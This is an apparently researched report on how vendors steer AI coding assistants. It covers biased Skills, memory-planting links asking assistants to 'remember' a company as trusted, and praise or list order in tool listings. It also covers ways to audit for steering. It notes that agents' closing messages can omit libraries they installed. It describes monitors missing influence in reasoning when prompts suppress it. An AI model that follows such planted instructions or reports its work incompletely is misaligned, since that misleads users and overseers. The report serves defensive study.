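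The main results also don't show that an attacker can reach these rates with well-hidden text. The researchers' scoring system could reward text for looking legitimate and penalise it for openly naming the package. For the main tests, they switched both off and rewarded only use of the package, to find the upper limit of the effect. Some of the automated scanners they tried flagged the altered Skills, while others missed them.

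The attack used a package that did not exist, so the results may not carry over to a real vendor. An assistant has less reason to distrust a real email service than an unknown package, but it may also have learned a strong preference for a competitor. The plain-text rates and the results on uv suggest that an ordinary recommendation in a file the assistant trusts may sometimes be enough to steer it toward a vendor.

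### What researchers have found in Skill marketplaces

Developers can get Skills from public marketplaces, also called Skill hubs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes how Skill authors upload a Skill or link to a repository that contains it, and users search the catalogue and install what they want. On 9 March 2026, ClawHub offered 18,412 Skills, SkillsDirectory 36,109 and skills.sh 86,800, according to *Context Matters* (2026). *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 listings to 73,193 in a month.

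The documented cases of abuse mostly involve theft and malware. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of ClawHub in which researchers confirmed by hand that 76 Skills were malicious, including some that installed malware or sent private data to an attacker. The researchers counted copies published under different names separately and left out suspicious Skills they had no time to check. Island found that attackers also spread fake Skills through GitHub repositories.

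There appears to be no well-documented case of a marketplace Skill that secretly favoured a legitimate company's product, but researchers have mostly looked for malware. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted the Skills it flagged into classes such as openly malicious, secretly malicious and tools for security testing, with no class for undisclosed promotion. A Skill that recommends a real email service contains no harmful code and steals nothing, so a search for malware would probably count it as harmless.

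### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

There is better evidence of companies trying to promote themselves through saved memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on web pages with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's chat assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may treat the company's own claim as the user's preference in later conversations.

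Microsoft's researchers studied links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and online software. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples were requests to treat the company as an authority or a source to cite, but the most aggressive were attempts to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools and website plugins marketed to companies as a way to get into assistants' memory.

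The study shows that companies are willing to try this, but it counted only attempts. It did not measure how many assistants saved the entry or how often a saved entry changed a recommendation. Because the sample consisted of links from email, it also doesn't show how common these buttons are on the web. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a large cloud contract because of a planted memory is fictional. The company says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported in Copilot.

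#### Whether such links could affect a coding assistant

The links Microsoft found were for chat assistants. For such a link to change which package a coding assistant installs, the chat assistant would first have to save the link's instruction to memory. The coding assistant would then have to load that same memory, treat the instruction as relevant to the task, and give it more weight than the project's files and its own preferences. An instruction to cite a company's blog as a trusted source is also quite different from an instruction to install its package.

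The second condition often fails. Claude Code keeps its notes in a folder on the developer's computer, normally with a separate set for each repository, and does not share them between machines. An entry in an online chat assistant's memory would not automatically appear there. The entry could still influence the coding agent if a developer asks the chat assistant which email service to use and passes on the answer.

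GitHub's Copilot Memory stores personal preferences, which follow a user from one repository to another, and facts about a repository, which all its contributors share. A mistaken fact from one developer's session could therefore affect a whole team. Since May, Copilot's request to save an entry has shown which type it is, according to GitHub (2026).

GitHub reduces this risk by storing each fact with references to the code that supports it. In an example from GitHub (2026), Copilot notes that a version number must match in three files and records the line where each one appears. An agent can then check those lines before relying on the note. A false claim that a project uses a certain email service should fail this check, because no code supports it. The check is less useful for a preference about what to install next, since the code doesn't exist yet. It also doesn't test whether an existing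 choice was a good one, so a claim about a service added through steering would pass. GitHub also deletes entries that nobody has used for 28 days.

#### Signs of a planted memory

Microsoft recommends looking at where a link leads before clicking it. A link is suspicious if it leads to an AI assistant's website and includes a ready-made prompt with words such as "remember", "trusted source", "authoritative source", "in future conversations" or "cite". Security teams can search for these links in email, chat messages, click logs and browser histories. A match shows that a company tried to influence an assistant and that someone may have clicked the link, but not that the assistant saved anything.

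The saved entries are therefore worth checking next. Microsoft advises users to delete any they don't remember creating, and to ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation and give its sources. Reading the entries is more reliable than asking, because the assistant's explanation may leave out what influenced the recommendation.

In Claude Code, the notes are ordinary text files that a developer can edit or delete through `/memory`. Copilot users can review their preferences in their personal settings, while a repository's owner controls its shared facts. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* warns that asking the agent to forget one of these online entries only downvotes it. To remove it permanently, the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings.

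### Skills and extensions from vendors

Vendors also supply guidance openly, often for good reasons. A model's knowledge of a product can be out of date, and a Skill can list the packages the vendor has retired and the functions it has renamed. In Anthropic's *Q&A*, Andrew Qu of Vercel says the company combines Skills for its libraries and platform with an MCP server in one plugin, so that people can work faster "with the tools they already know".

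Vercel openly says that its plugin "shapes how your agent thinks about Vercel". According to the company, the plugin gives the agent a description of Vercel's products at the start of a session, including how they relate and when to use one instead of another. The agent can then load more detailed Skills when it needs them.

An early version did this much more widely. In April 2026, users in a Hacker News discussion, *The Vercel plugin on Claude Code wants to read your prompts*, shared a complaint that the plugin added its Skills to sessions that had nothing to do with Vercel, using about 19,000 tokens in each session. Qu, posting as andrewqu, said Vercel had kept the plugin active everywhere because it also wanted to help with new projects, such as an AI chat app. The developer of such a project may not have chosen a hosting company yet.

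Vercel has since limited the plugin's opening text to empty folders and projects that appear to use Vercel or the frameworks Next.js and eve. Empty folders matter most for vendor choice, because agents seldom add a new dependency to an established project. Nobody has published a test of whether the plugin makes agents choose Vercel more often. It may have little effect on hosting choices for JavaScript sites, since Claude Code already chose Vercel for every such project in Ong and Vikati's February survey. It could have more effect on choices such as storage, where Vercel faces stronger competition.

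Claude Code includes a Skill for Anthropic's own products. It loads automatically when the project's code imports one of Anthropic's packages, by which point someone has usually already decided to use Claude. The Skill may make the developer less likely to switch away from Claude, but it influences the first choice less than guidance that loads in an empty folder.

Editor extensions can also write rule files. Codacy and Sonar sell tools that check code for problems, and both want assistants to run these tools on the code they generate. Codacy says its extension creates the necessary rules in the developer's workspace, while people who install only its MCP server have to write them themselves. Sonar's extension adds a rules file only when the user selects "Introduce SonarQube Rules File" from a menu. Both companies document this behavior, but developers are more likely to know about a file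 they asked for.

### When vendor guidance becomes covert

Users can tell from the Vercel plugin's name that it will favour Vercel. If an email company wrote a Skill called "email best practices" whose instructions always led to its own package, users could not tell that from the name. The recommendation would be covert if the Skill was presented as neutral advice, but stating the Skill's author and purpose would make it open.

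The guidance should also match its description. A developer who installs a Skill for help with an existing Resend account has agreed to advice on using Resend. The developer has not agreed to a Skill that also tells the assistant to replace other companies' services whenever it finds them, even if the Skill carries the vendor's name. A vendor can avoid this problem by limiting its instructions to projects that already use the product, or by having the assistant tell the user that the recommendation comes from the vendor.

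People can lose track of who wrote even openly disclosed guidance as it spreads. For example, if a developer commits an extension's rule file to the team's repository, colleagues may not know that a vendor wrote it. The team could add a line at the top of the file that names the vendor and explains why the file is there. The assistant could also name the file when it recommends the vendor's product, which would help colleagues who never open the file.

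## Tool listings and the wording that gets a service picked

A tool listing is much shorter than a Skill, often only a few lines, but the assistant sees it when deciding which service to use. The company behind the service writes the listing. In tests, praising a service in its listing or moving the listing to the top changed a large share of models' picks, even when the services did exactly the same job.

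### How an assistant picks among connected services

A listing gives the tool's name, a description and its input fields, such as recipient, subject and body. If a developer has connected two email services and asks the assistant to send an email, the model compares the services' listings with the request, picks a tool and fills in the fields. The harness then passes the call to the chosen service's server.

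*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that the model chooses a tool from its listing alone, without seeing the code behind it, so it can't check that the service does what the listing claims. When several servers do the same job, the model chooses between them mainly by the quality of their descriptions, according to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026). Products can also use other information. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT suggests an app, the model considers the earlier conversation, any brands mentioned by the user or in the search results, and whether the user has already linked an account.

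A package usually stays in a project once the assistant has installed it, but the model can choose a different tool for every request. A provider that charges per call earns a little more each time the model chooses its listing. The harness includes the listing in the model's context, so the provider doesn't have to get a page into search results first, as it would with GEO.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, tried to estimate how much money is at stake. Their main example was Brave Search, which charged $5 per 1,000 calls. They assumed 170,000 installations, with 1% of users paying for ten calls a day:

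170,000 × 0.01 × 10 × ($5 ÷ 1,000) × 365 ≈ $31,000 a year

The paper gives the result as $310,250, which is ten times too high. That figure makes up three quarters of the total used for the paper's main estimate, that manipulated listings could divert more than $200,000 a year among web-search servers. The true amount is unknown, but rewriting a description costs almost nothing, so even the smaller sum gives server operators a reason to try it.

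### Wang's paired listings

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether ordinary sales language changes which tool a model chooses. (This Wang is not the lead author of *MPMA*.) The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model received a request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool.

Wang built each pair of listings from standard blocks of text so that the two differed in only one feature. Wang used four kinds of praise: superlatives such as "world-class", claims of popularity, approval by experts, and promises of happy users. The praise contained no numbers and no words about what the tool could do, and neutral filler kept the two descriptions about the same length. Each pair appeared in both orders.

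Wang preregistered these experiments, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Wang tested nano on 11 applications, such as weather forecasts and email, and mini on only three of those to save money. Wang then ran a final test on applications held out of the earlier analysis, three for nano and two for mini. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a tool's share of the picks.

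| Change to one listing | Nano, main test | Nano, held-out | Mini, main test | Mini, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31.2 | +17.2 | +39.2 | +23.1 |
| Claim of popularity | +17.8 | +9.0 | +15.9 | +0.2 |
| Expert approval | +6.6 | −3.8 | +24.0 | +2.3 |
| Promise of happy users | +5.9 | +1.3 | +4.2 | +3.9 |
| All four kinds of praise | +43.7 | +35.0 | +43.1 | +31.5 |
| Checkable specification | +28.0 | +27.0 | +39.6 | +22.1 |
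| First place instead of second (identical listings) | +71.8 | +65.0 | +71.7 | +35.0 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. A specification that a user could check, such as a weather forecast's resolution, worked about as well as a single superlative, so the models apparently gave checkable claims no more weight than praise.

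Combined praise also had an effect in the held-out applications. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there after Wang corrected for the number of tests, but this part of the experiment was too small to detect effects smaller than about 16 points. Wang calls all the preregistered results provisional because independent raters have not yet confirmed that the praise contains no checkable claims.

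### When praise outweighs ability

Wang also tested the praise on a tool that could not do what the user had asked. Combined praise raised that tool's picks by 13 points in nano and 14 in mini. Nano's result did not meet the rule Wang had set in advance, which also required at least two kinds of praise to have an effect on their own.

After seeing the data, Wang separated the tools by what was wrong with them. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the problem was a number that was too small, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the incapable tool from 16% to 51% of trials, and raised mini's rate from 0% to 21%.

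The mistakes were most common when the comparison took some work. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half of the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Mini made this mistake only in web search, where in 43% of trials with praise it picked a tool that returned five results for a request that needed 15. Wang chose the split between numbers and coverage afterwards, and it rests on only four numeric applications for nano and two for mini. In the held-out applications, nano again made the mistake more often with praise (31%, up from 5%), while mini never picked the incapable tool.

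### How Claude differed

In an earlier, exploratory study, Wang compared a sales-heavy description with a neutral one in five models. All five picked the sales-heavy version more often, from 68% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to about 95% for DeepSeek-V3. But that version was also longer and included words about the tool's abilities, and Wang had picked applications where earlier runs showed large effects. The direction of these results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

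Claude did not respond to any single kind of praise. When one sales-heavy tool competed with four others, Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with 100% for the other three models tested. Claude was also less likely than the others to choose a sales-heavy search tool that returned five results instead of ten (28%, against 75% to 100%). But it was the only model that ever picked a sales-heavy tool with the wrong coverage, which it did in 18% of trials.

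When Wang offered two neutral listings, Claude picked the second in 79% of trials, while the other models strongly preferred the first. Claude's preference may not be stable, because Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that the same Claude model usually preferred the first tool. In one set of comparisons between two order-placing tools, it picked the first every time unless their input fields differed. The two studies used different tasks, and only Wang forced the model to call a tool, so a tester shouldn't assume that Claude favours either position.

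### One email request, four versions of the listings

Wang's results for nano show how much a listing can matter. In the example below, services A and B both send an email and report whether it arrived. The first two steps use averages over all 11 applications, and the last two use Wang's email tests, with 40 trials per figure.

1. **Order.** The two listings are identical and A comes first. A gets about 86 of every 100 picks and B gets 14, a gap of 72 points. If they swap places, B gets the 86.
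2. **Praise.** A is now in second place, but its provider adds all four kinds of praise. A gets 98 of every 100 picks. In mini the same change gives A 82, about as many as a plain listing gets in first place.
3. **A limit in the description.** The user wants to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. A allows three recipients per message and B allows 500, and each description says so in its last sentence. Without praise, nano never picks A. When A's listing also contains praise, nano picks it in 20% of trials in one experiment and in 30% in another that used the same kind of listing.
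4. **A limit in its own field.** Each listing now shows the recipient limit under a separate label, and A's praise under another. Nano picks B in 98% of trials. Deleting the praise as well leaves the figure about the same, at 95%.

### Other ways to change the pick

Several earlier experiments also found that a few words can change a model's choice. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) copied 258 tools and edited only the copies' descriptions. When they added a sentence that called the tool the most effective and urged the model to use it, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the copy more than seven times as often as the original. When they combined several edits, GPT-4.1 used the copy correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%.

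The effect of an edit varied by model. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" worked particularly well on OpenAI's models. Claims about GitHub stars slightly increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

The *MPMA* experiments were closer to testing a coding assistant because they ran in Cline, an add-on for the VS Code editor. One promotional server competed with five others that did the same job. Calling its tool the best in the world got the server picked every time in almost all of the tests. With subtler advertising, it was picked from 22% of the time in GPT-4o to 92% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over four advertising styles and eight kinds of server. Wang and colleagues compared these rates with an equal share of one in six, which they assumed rather than measured. List order alone can give one tool most of the picks, so it may explain part of the difference.

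A provider can also use its own usage figures to refine its listing. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model revised a tool's name and description up to ten times and kept the version that was picked most often. With five tools competing, the revised tool's average share of picks rose from about 20% to 82% in DeepSeek, 49% in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 34% in Llama 3.1. These figures come from each tool's best round, so they somewhat overstate the effect. A fixed promotional ending, with no revision, did better in five of the six models.

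#### Bias when nobody is promoting anything

Providers' ordinary listings also get very unequal shares. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable services and measured how far the picks were from an equal split:

Bias = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

Here pᵢ is service i's share of the picks and K is the number of services. If one of five services gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which means 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. The models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of the newer ones favoured the same services, so one provider could gain or lose across several assistants at once.

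The best predictor of a service's share of selections was how closely its description matched the request, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. The model's familiarity with a service also helped. One service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8% after the researchers further trained a small Qwen model on text full of its listing.

Blankenstein and colleagues found little consistent effect of promotional wording, which seems to contradict the other studies. However, they looked for patterns among 50 listings that differed in many ways. Wang's and Faghih's teams added the wording themselves and kept everything else the same, which is a much better way to detect its effect.

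#### Input fields

A tool's input fields, which mainly tell the model how to call it, can matter more than its description. Li and colleagues changed one part of a listing at a time, using five models and five tasks, two of which were creating issues and pull requests for a code repository. After allowing for position, they estimated that the typical change to the input fields multiplied the odds of a pick by about 46, and the typical change to the server's name by about 4. Tool names rarely made a difference. Sneh and colleagues had found that names mattered, but their revised names could contain boasts, while Li and colleagues compared ordinary ones.

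In the email task, calling the recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to` reduced a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Calling it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an account number, since adding the same explanation to both tools' fields removed the drop. An honest provider could lose nearly all its calls because of such a name and never learn why.

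A clear requirement could override listing order. When the request asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when the tool also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

### Whether stronger models resist

More capable models seem better at rejecting a tool that can't do the job. In Wang's tests, the mini model chose such tools less often than the nano model. Blankenstein and colleagues also found less bias in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

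There is little sign that stronger models ignore wording when both tools can do the job. Praise influenced mini's choices as much as nano's. Of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested, o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, was the most sensitive to wording. When a tool's description urged the model to call it, o4-mini used that tool 17 times as often as its competitors, on average. In the *ToolTweak* experiments, the small Llama model was the hardest to influence, perhaps because it followed the listings less closely in general.

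List order still strongly affects newer models. Li and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in August and September 2026. When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials. The researchers turned off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, and none of these studies tested the most capable models. It is therefore unclear whether a leading agent that reasons for longer would be less affected by list order.

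### Why honest providers write praise too

Wang describes the competition between providers as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off. In the preregistered tests, combined praise multiplied the odds that nano would pick a tool by about 23. If two equal services both praise themselves, each gets half the calls. If one of them stops, its share falls to 1 ÷ (23 + 1), or about 4%. Praise is therefore worth paying for until it costs 92% of what a provider would earn from an equal share:

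(0.50 − 0.04) ÷ 0.50 = 0.92

The figure for mini is 82%. If both providers praise their services, their shares stay the same as before, even though both have paid for the writing.

This calculation assumes that promotional wording still works when many listings use it. In one *MPMA* test, six of eight servers for telling the time had promotional listings. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always picked a plain one, and their explanations cited a preference for the most straightforward tool, while GPT-4o and Qwen3 still picked a promotional one. A plain description may therefore become an advantage when most listings are promotional, but a test of one kind of server is weak evidence for that.

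### Remedies and what they cost honest providers

#### Separate fields and less sales text

In Wang's best-known result, showing limits in separate fields raised nano's rate of picking the capable tool from 49% to 88%. The version with fields also left out the praise, so that comparison combines two changes. The table separates the two changes for the four applications with numeric limits.

| How the listing shows the limit | Nano picks the capable tool, no praise | Nano picks the capable tool, praise on the weaker one |
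|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary description | 84% | 49% |
| In a separate field | 88% | 75% |

Removing only the praise raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 84%, most of the way to the best result. Fields help mainly when the praise stays. For mini, fields made no difference until Wang also removed the sales text, which raised correct picks from 87% to 100%.

Providers need some time to fill in the fields, which suit services whose advantages are easy to state as numbers. A provider with unusually clear error messages may have nowhere to mention them. The model can't distinguish a false limit from a true one, so the directory or the harness's maker would have to check the entries, and small providers might wait longer for approval. Wang did not test such checks.

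Removing sales text can hurt honest providers, because an editor may mistake true statements for advertising. "Actively maintained" is useful to know if it is true, but it was also one of the most effective edits in Faghih and colleagues' tests. Automatic rewriting carries the same risk and, if done carelessly, could also delete explanations of the input fields, which tended to get a tool picked more often in Li and colleagues' tests. Sneh and colleagues had the model restate every description neutrally before it chose, which cut the revised tools' share from 82% to 49% in DeepSeek but only from 74% to 63% in GPT-OSS. When they revised the listings to get around this defence, the share in DeepSeek rose again to 60%.

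#### Random order

Shuffling the list takes little effort and gives every provider an equal chance at the best position. The model may still choose a tool because it comes first, so shuffling doesn't make any single pick better. A provider listed first because it suited the request would lose that advantage.

Blankenstein and colleagues used a small model to shortlist the tools that could handle a request, then had a program pick one at random. The shortlists almost never included an unsuitable tool, but they left out about 11% of the suitable ones, whose providers had no chance of getting that call. Picking at random also gives providers no reward for being faster or cheaper. In a coding project, the developer would probably want the same email service every time, so random choice makes more sense for one-off lookups than for anything the project will depend on.

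#### Labels, warnings and rules

In Wang's exploratory study, adding a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy listing reduced its share of picks by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models and by 3 points in the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. The labeled tool still led in every model except Claude, which picked it about a third of the time. These figures come from three consumer applications, and several of the effects become uncertain when the analysis accounts for that small number.

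A provider that discloses a payment with a label on its listing could lose calls to one that hides a similar arrangement, or to one that pays nothing and praises itself. Wang did not test the label on a neutral listing, so it isn't known how many calls an accurate, modest description would lose by carrying it.

Warning the model burdens honest providers the least, but it also had the smallest effect. When Wang told the models in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners, Claude's picks of the sales-heavy tool fell by 12 points, and the other four models' picks hardly changed.

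The company that runs a directory can also ban some kinds of wording. OpenAI's plugin guidelines, which cover both ChatGPT and Codex, prohibit descriptions and other text that manipulate how the model selects other plugins, such as an instruction to prefer one plugin over others. The rule doesn't clearly prohibit calling one's own service "world-class", so a provider that omits such praise out of caution may lose calls to one that includes it.

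## Testing an assistant for steering

If a coding assistant keeps picking the same vendor, someone may have steered it, or the vendor may suit the task. A tester can run the same requests with and without the suspected sources of influence to see whether the picks change, then remove one source at a time to find out which is responsible. This works well for text in files and web pages, but poorly for a preference the model learned in training, because nobody can switch that preference off for the comparison.

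### How to run the test

Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, set out a plan for testing how instruction files, Skills and MCP servers change what Claude Code and Codex install. They fixed the plan before collecting any data and have no results yet, but most of the design also suits an audit for steering:

1. Write requests that name no product and don't hint at one. Lulla and Zhang have colleagues look for hints in each request and revise it until two rounds of review in a row find none. The requests should also look like ordinary work, in case a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.
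2. Keep everything else the same. Each run should start from an identical copy of the project in a fresh container (an isolated environment), with the same versions of the model and harness. The project's code needs particular care. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) treats code close to the task, code in similar parts of the project and explicit rules as separate influences on an agent's choice between equivalent options.
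3. Alternate between the two conditions, so that a change in search results or an unannounced model update affects both. If the request lists several services, change their order from run to run, as Catal and colleagues did in VIBench.
4. Repeat the runs, because an agent can answer the same request differently each time. Lulla and Zhang first try 20 combinations of task, agent and language five times each. If the decision to install a library or write the code is the same all five times in fewer than 80% of them, they will run the whole experiment three times.
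5. Record what the agent installed, including the version and the registry it came from, and note when it chose no vendor. Lulla and Zhang also separate libraries that the code uses from those it imports and never calls.
6. Compare the results with a baseline. If there is a difference, remove one possible source at a time and run the requests again.

Testers should record the assistant's closing message separately. Lulla and Zhang will measure how complete such messages are by calculating the percentage of the new libraries used by the agent that it also names. An agent that uses four new libraries and names three scores 75%, and a tester who relied on its message would miss the fourth.

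### A worked example

Suppose a team suspects that a Skill called "email best practices" favours one vendor. (The numbers here are invented.) Without the Skill, the agent installs the vendor's package in 120 of 400 runs, or 30%. With the Skill, it does so in 168 of 400, or 42%. The difference is 12 percentage points, but some of it could be chance. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the team repeated the whole test:

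√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 5 to 19 points. It excludes zero, so the Skill probably changes the agent's picks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

#### Why repeated runs are not independent

This calculation treats all 400 runs in each condition as independent, but they aren't if the team wrote only a few requests and ran each one many times. One request may mention a framework that the vendor supports especially well, so the agent picks the vendor nearly every time. The fiftieth run of that request adds very little evidence about what the agent would do with a different request.

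The simplest remedy is to calculate the difference for each request separately and then see how much those differences vary:

interval = average difference ± t × s ÷ √k

Here k is the number of requests and s is the standard deviation of their differences. The multiplier t is about 2.0 for 40 requests and 2.4 for eight. The table shows the same 12-point result under three designs.

| Runs in each condition | Standard deviation between requests | 95% interval |
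|---|---|---|
| 400 independent runs | Not needed | 5 to 19 points |
| 40 requests, 10 runs each | 30 points | 2 to 22 points |
| 8 requests, 50 runs each | 22 points | −7 to 31 points |

In the last row, the Skill gained the vendor 24 extra picks on each of two requests and none on the other six. The team has good evidence that the Skill affects those two requests, but can't conclude that it affects email requests in general. Running the same eight requests more often would hardly narrow the interval, so the team should write new ones.

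Researchers often use a bootstrap instead. They repeatedly draw whole requests at random, each with all its runs, and recalculate the result to see how much it varies. Catal and colleagues did this 10,000 times for VIBench.

#### How many runs are enough

The team can estimate in advance how many independent runs it needs in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

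Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pick rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 30% to 40%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or roughly 350 runs in each condition. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 runs in each.

Repeating requests increases the number of runs needed. If the team runs each request ten times and the differences between requests have a standard deviation of 30 points, it needs about 71 requests to detect the 10-point rise. That is about 710 runs in each condition, twice as many as without repetition.

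Quick checks can detect only very large effects. Bagmar and Saraf calculate that when an agent catches an attack in six of ten runs, its true detection rate could be from 31% to 83%.

### Removing one source at a time

Once the team has found a difference, it can use the table below to look for the cause.

| Source | How to remove it | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Turn off search and page fetching, or supply saved pages without the suspect one | With no search at all, the agent relies more on its training |
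| Documentation | Delete the recommendation or restore an earlier version | The project may need the package |
| Skills and rule files | Disable one file at a time | Another copy may load from a personal or company folder |
| Saved memory | Start with an empty memory | Online and local memories may be separate |
| Tool listings | Replace the description with a neutral one | Disconnecting the tool would also change the order of the list |
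| System prompt | Run the same model in a harness whose prompt the tester controls | The tools and permissions change as well |

Removing a whole Skill also removes its useful instructions, so a more precise test keeps the Skill and replaces only the vendor's name with a competitor's. If the agent's picks switch to the competitor, the Skill's recommendation is causing them. Wang's paired tool listings used the same principle.

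The tester also has to check that the agent read the suspect text. Lulla and Zhang record whether the agent used each Skill or MCP server, because an unused one is effectively absent from the run. If the email Skill loaded in only half the runs, an average effect of 12 points across all runs could mean 24 points in the runs where it loaded.

Two sources can contain the same recommendation. For example, the agent may have saved a memory note about the vendor after following the Skill in an earlier session. Removing only the Skill or only the note may then leave the picks unchanged, and the team could wrongly conclude that neither affects them. To avoid this, the team should also remove every source and add them back one at a time.

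Testing six sources makes a false alarm more likely than testing one. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at a threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The team can use a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.008, and confirm any finding on requests it hasn't used before.

### What a baseline can show

A tester can compare an assistant's picks with several baselines, which answer different questions.

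| Baseline | What a difference suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | The assistant favours the vendor more than customers do | Sales figures include old projects, while assistants have the most freedom in new ones |
| Other companies' models | The preference is specific to this model or its maker | The models learned from different data |
| An earlier version | Something changed between versions | New training data, different tuning or a new harness |
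| The same model without the suspected text | The text changes the picks | The text may be accurate and useful |

Other models are a poor baseline if the same influence reaches all of them. A misleading web page could raise a vendor's share in every assistant that searches the web, so comparing the assistants would show no difference. Catal and colleagues acknowledge that even VIBench's matched controls can't fully remove the effects of market dominance, good documentation or a service that suits the task. The Gini index can't replace these controls because it measures only concentration.

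Running the same model without the suspected text gives the best evidence of whether the text changed its recommendations, but no baseline proves intent. In the email example, the Skill's author may sincerely think the vendor is the best choice. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a payment, a hidden connection to the vendor, or earlier drafts that the author tested on assistants to get the vendor recommended more often.

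### Detecting promotion in an answer

Users seldom notice promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine that ranked the sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade reported any bias. The researchers also scored how accurately these people identified the promoted books, giving zero to those who had noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9%, and it fell to 9.5% when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. A lack of complaints from users is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is neutral.

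Software can do much better when an answer contains an advertisement. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from AI search services, some with ads inserted by language models. They then had newer models write subtler ads that gave factual reasons for choosing a product. The test included 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from those counts and the published accuracy figures.

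| Detector | Ads found, original style | Ads found, subtle style | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a language model that labels each word | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| MiniLM, a smaller model that compares sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Random forest, a simpler word-based method | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% |

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if ads are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a subtle ad. MiniLM would find about 63 of them and wrongly flag about 100 clean answers. ModernBERT would find 99 and wrongly flag about 20.

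Detectors can also do worse on new data. *JU-NLP at Touché* reports a detector that scored 0.99 out of 1 on its developers' own test. Missed ads and false alarms both lower this score. In another evaluation, the detector scored 0.51 because it found only 34.6% of the ads, although 97.7% of the answers it flagged did contain one.

These tools look for promotional wording, which a steered coding assistant may not produce. An import line for an email package looks the same whether the assistant chose the package on merit or because of a misleading Skill. A detector may help find sales language in the assistant's explanation, but the only way to tell whether something changed the choice is to compare picks.

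### Whether the assistant's reasons reveal the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester can search that text for the suspected influence. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tests how well this works on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. In one experiment, the models could choose any Python library for a coding task. The researchers added a remark against the library a model usually chose, such as a concern about how its contributors were treated, and checked the model's reasoning whenever it switched libraries.

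A monitor model found the remark's influence in the reasoning behind 93% of the switches. The detection rate fell to 57% when the system prompt told the models to treat non-engineering context as background noise. A company might add such an instruction to make its assistant more objective, but in this test it also made the remaining influence harder to detect. A different instruction, to acknowledge non-technical context briefly and then give a technical analysis, lowered the detection rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 74% to 22%.

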